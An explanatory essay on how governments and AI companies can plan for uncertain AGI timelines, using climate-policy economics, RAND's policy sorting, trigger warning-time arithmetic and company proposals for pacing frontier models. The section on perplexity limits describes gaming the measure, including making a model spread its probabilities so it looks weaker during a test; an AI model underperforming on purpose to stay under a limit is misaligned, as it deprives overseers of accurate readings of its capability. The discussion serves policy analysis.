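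A common target at the time was 450 parts per million (ppm). Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so with a preindustrial level of 280 ppm and a sensitivity of S, the long-run warming is

S × log2(450 / 280) = 0.68 × S

If climate sensitivity (S) is 3°C, the planet warms by about 2°C, which was the aim. If S is 4.5°C, it warms by 3.1°C, and governments would have to hold carbon dioxide to about 380 ppm, a level already reached in 2007, to stay within 2°C. A government that discovered a high sensitivity decades later would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air as well as stop emitting it.

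RealClimate agreed that governments should adjust their targets, but objected that Allen and Frame made it sound as if targets could always be tightened later. Tightening them would take quick action and forward thinking, which are usually scarce, and any delay would probably push the planet past its temperature limit. The blog recommended starting well below 450 ppm and revising from there. One reader noticed that Allen and Frame had themselves warned that politicians might be unable to lower a target once it was set, which is hard to reconcile with trusting later generations to lower it.

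Adjusting also requires good measurements. Cooke et al. (2015) studied CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission that could determine how fast the planet is warming with fewer years of data than existing satellites need. Learning the rate sooner could be worth a lot if a high rate would make governments switch to a stricter policy. Learning that the rate is low would save them from cutting emissions more than necessary.

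### What information is worth

The value of information is the amount by which it lowers the expected cost of a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coastal government estimates a 40% chance that climate sensitivity is high. Sea defences cost $3 billion and prevent $10 billion of flood damage if sensitivity is high, but none if it is low.

- With no further information, building costs $3 billion and not building costs 0.4 × 10, or $4 billion, on average. The country should build.
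- If scientists can tell it the answer first, the country builds only when sensitivity is high. Its average cost falls to 0.4 × 3, or $1.2 billion, so the answer is worth $1.8 billion.
- If the scientists are right only 80% of the time, the average cost is about $2.1 billion and their advice is worth about $0.9 billion.

The advice is worth nothing if the country would build the defences regardless, or if the answer comes after the floods. Waiting can also make the defences more expensive. If they cost $6 billion by the time a definite answer arrives, the country expects to pay 0.4 × 6, or $2.4 billion, and should still wait. If they cost more than $7.5 billion by then, it should build now. In these terms, RealClimate's objection is that cutting emissions late is too expensive to justify waiting.

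The ten-trillion-dollar estimate mentioned earlier came from a calculation of this kind for the whole world by Chris Hope, a climate policy economist at Cambridge. He estimated the value of narrowing the range for the transient climate response, which is the warming after 70 years in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year and so doubles. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) reports that halving the traditional range of 1 to 2.8°C would be worth $10.3 trillion if it happened in time to change emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if by 2030.

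Hope acknowledged the main objection, that governments may not act on the information. The 2020 assessment also can't be credited with $10 trillion, because it narrowed the range for a different measure of sensitivity. In Hope's estimates, a ten-year delay in getting the information reduced its value by only about 6%. Information about AGI could lose its value much faster, since a reliable answer in 2030 would be little help to a government if AGI had arrived in 2029.

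### When a small chance of disaster decides

The example of the sea defences has only two outcomes, and neither is ruinous. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes can matter more than all the others combined. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he averaged 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. Warming could also release methane and carbon dioxide from frozen soils. Allowing for this, he estimated about a 5% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes more than 10°C of warming, and about a 1% chance that it causes more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

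We can learn little about such extremes from past experience, so the probability we assign them falls only slowly as they get worse. The harm rises steeply, and if it rises steeply enough, the expected loss has no limit and society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

To get a finite answer, someone has to put a value on the survival of civilisation. In one of Weitzman's examples, society values it at 1,000 times its consumption and faces a 0.5% chance of losing it. Multiplying the two gives 5, and with Weitzman's assumption about risk aversion, society should give up 5/(1 + 5), or 83%, of its consumption to remove the danger. The same formula gives 33% if the chance is 0.05% and 5% if it is 0.005%, so the right policy depends on a probability too small for anyone to measure.

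William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) showed that the probability of extreme outcomes has to fall slowly and that losing the last of one's consumption has to count as infinitely bad. Under the second assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance that it will hit. No society behaves like that. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem leaves out policies. If nobody can stop the worst asteroids, the chance of one is no reason to choose one policy over another.

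Nordhaus is right about the infinity, but Weitzman's more modest claim still holds. Leaving rare cases out of a calculation can lead to badly wrong advice. The climate figures have become less alarming. Sherwood and colleagues estimate only a 5% chance that sensitivity is above 4.7°C, although their measure leaves out the gases that frozen soils might release.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might compare with climate change, but worried about them less. He thought the slowness of climate change left some room to learn and correct course, though the long life of carbon dioxide took much of that room away. AI reverses both conditions. It may change within months, but a company can switch off a data centre in a day. (It cannot recall a model once outsiders have copied it.)

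### The costs of acting too early and too late

Sarma and colleagues set out a similar argument for AI. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare in the 2020s and AGI arrives in 2050, they will have paid early for testing facilities and skilled staff that are useful anyway. But the report also gives the case against planning too heavily around early dates. Bad regulation can protect large companies from small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions it prevents. People easily overlook these harms because they are spread thinly and come late.

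A simple rule shows how much the imbalance matters. Let p be the chance that AGI comes in a given period, E the cost of preparing if it doesn't come, and L the extra harm from being unprepared if it does. Preparing is better on average when p × L is more than (1 − p) × E, or

p > E / (E + L)

For an intelligence explosion before 2029, with Kokotajlo's chance just over 50% and Erdil's about 20%, the rule gives these choices:

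| Harm of being late (L) compared with cost of being early (E) | Prepare if the chance is above | Kokotajlo's forecast | Erdil's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Prepare, narrowly | Don't prepare |
| 3 times as large | 25% | Prepare | Don't prepare |
| 9 times as large | 10% | Prepare | Prepare |

The two forecasts lead to different choices only if acting too late is roughly one to four times as bad as acting too early. Both favor a precaution that has little downside and guards against a severe harm, so the government can take it without an agreed date.

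The rule is easy to abuse. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. In the formula, they would raise L until even a tiny probability justifies the spending. Weitzman's theorem has the same problem. Nordhaus's asteroid example suggests a partial remedy, which is to include in L only the harm that the measure would prevent.

### RAND's sorting of policies

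Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, separate policies that are worth having whenever AGI comes from those that make sense only for certain dates. Expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international talks would be useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, even if AI by then works on different principles. Imposing strict safety requirements in the next year or two makes sense only if AGI comes early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs before helping workers makes sense only if it comes late.

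They also match each area of policy to the evidence that should prompt action:

| Area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model shows a dangerous ability, even before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research, skills and infrastructure | Continuously | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
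| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Governments can measure these effects and respond in proportion |

For the last row, the report acknowledges that a government can wait before paying displaced workers more, but needs years to build the payment systems.

The report proposes the two triggers mentioned earlier for reassessing the whole plan: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Both are harder to observe than they sound. Take a three-week project to be 120 working hours. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so at one doubling every four months AI would reach 120 hours in about March 2027. But METR's interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Given the same doubling time, AI may have passed the trigger as early as May 2026,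 or may not pass it until August 2027. These dates are for a 50% success rate, and requiring 80% could add many months.

The report also cautions against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. The report concludes that people cannot specify thresholds well in advance and will argue about what they mean when the time comes. It favors using indicators to guide a continuing assessment instead.

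Their caution is reasonable for the response but less so for the review. If officials have to argue about whether to meet, they lose time they may not have. A government could commit to meeting within two weeks of a warning sign and still leave open how to respond.

### How much warning a trigger gives

A trigger works only if

warning time > time to confirm the sign + time to decide + time to act

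Suppose the warning sign is a coding uplift of 5x, and the action must be finished before an Automated Coder arrives at 20x. By the uplift formula given earlier, the excess over 1 has to grow from 4 to 19, which takes log2(19/4), or about 2.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, the warning time is about 11 months. It is probably shorter, because the doublings speed up in the AI Futures Project's full model. At 3.5 months per doubling, it is about 8 months.

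The same formula can be turned round to find the latest safe trigger. If an action takes T months in all, it has to start by the time uplift reaches

1 + 19 / 2^(T/5)

Some past cases indicate how long different actions take:

| Action | Past case | Time taken | Latest uplift at which to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess one company from the inside | METR's study of Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks | about 14x |
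| Bring a finished treaty into force | Paris Agreement, December 2015 to November 2016 | 11 months | about 5x |
| Upgrade security across a large organisation | "Zero trust" plan for US federal agencies, January 2022 to its deadline of September 2024 | 32 months | about 1.2x |
| Pass a major law | European Union's AI Act, April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 months | about 1.1x |
| Negotiate a treaty and bring it into force | Paris Agreement, from the decision to negotiate in December 2011 | 59 months | barely above 1x |

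Kokotajlo's estimate of uplift in August 2026 was already 2x. On his assumptions, therefore, a trigger comes too late for an ordinary major law, a large security upgrade or a new treaty, and governments should have started on all three before the August forecast. If the doubling time is really ten months, a trigger at 5x gives 22 months' warning, still too short for any of them.

Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the United States enacted the CARES Act, worth about $2 trillion, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. But it distributed much of the money through existing tax offices, unemployment schemes and loan programmes. Governments have no comparable institutions for inspecting an AI company's training runs.

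Uplift is also hard to measure, so the actual warning time could be much shorter or longer. If uplift appears to be 5x, only about five months remain if it is really 10x, and about 18 months if it is really 2.5x.

In the Forethought article, Ord warns that people who wait for the uncertainty to clear will be left with only the bluntest responses. A trigger can avoid this if planners finish the slow work beforehand. A legislature can pass a law now that grants the power to stop dangerous training and specifies what evidence would allow its use. Engineers can install stronger security now and leave its most inconvenient restrictions off until they are needed. The work left after the warning sign might then take only weeks.

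### Three proposals from AI companies

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. What it had observed from current models did not meet the threshold.

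The warning-time condition favours acting on expectations, because a company that waits to observe a faster pace needs months of data to be sure. Four months of delay would use up more than a third of an 11-month warning. Acting on expectations will cause more false alarms, but that is acceptable when acting late does more harm than acting early. The weakness is that the company makes the forecast itself, and outsiders can hardly show that it privately expected something else, whereas they can dispute a measurement if they have the data.

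Dario Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would create time instead of relying on a forecast. Among other legal requirements, he suggested that the leading companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's study of Anthropic took 77 days, so a similar check would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Even 90 days would be far too short for a new law or a major security upgrade.

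Repeated waits could add to the warning time. If companies built three much stronger models between 5x and 20x, and progress stopped during each wait, the warning time would rise from 11 months to between 17 and 20 months. The real gain would be smaller, because older models would keep helping with research during the waits. The rule also needs a test for whether a model is "much stronger".

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. If a model gives three successive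 words that actually occur probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4.

Perplexity has advantages as a trigger because it is a single number that changes gradually, and a company can calculate it while a model is still in training. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

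Kaplan works for a rival, but the objection is sound. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models grew more powerful. It could also have a model spread its probabilities more evenly over the possible next words during the test. This would worsen the measured perplexity, but the model would still rank the words in the same order and could do the same work. Companies are usually tempted to make their models look strong on benchmarks, but a score that can halt their work gives them a reason to make the models look weak.

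Using several warning signs makes a dangerous model harder to miss. Suppose three signs each have a 30% chance of missing one, and a review starts if any of them appears. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But false alarms become more common. If each sign gives one 10% of the time, and these are also independent, at least one sign does so 27% of the time. The extra signs don't help if a company can fool all three in the same way.

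### What to start now and what needs a bet

Most measures have a slow part and a fast part, and only the fast part can wait. The choices then look roughly like this:

| Measure | If AGI comes in 2028 | If AGI comes in 2045 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff and independent testing | Useful if work starts at once | Useful | Start now |
| Standard records of AI's role in AI research | Needed for any trigger | Useful | Start now |
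| Legal power to stop a dangerous training run | May be essential | Costs little while unused | Pass now, use on a sign |
| Higher payments to displaced workers | May be needed suddenly | Premature today | Build the system now, pay when jobs go |
| Tight limits on computing power | May prevent a disaster | Many years of lost benefits | Bet on an early date |
| A new research field or a ten-year training programme | Too late | Potentially very valuable | Bet on a late date |

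Forecasts still matter for bets on when AGI will arrive, and how to divide effort among those bets depends on how much difference the effort would make as well as how likely each timeline is. Tight limits on AI are the hardest case because they do the most good if a government imposes them before the warning signs are clear, but the most harm if AGI is far away. A government could reduce that harm by having the limits expire unless legislators vote to renew them.

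Sarma and colleagues would add support for domestic AI research to the measures that need no bet, since they think it should continue no matter when AGI arrives. Research on testing and security is probably useful whatever the date, but the claim is doubtful for research that makes AI more capable, because it may also bring AGI closer and shorten the warning that every trigger depends on. Lifland and colleagues, who want a deliberate slowdown, would count spending on capabilities as a bet that AGI is far away or will be safe when it comes.
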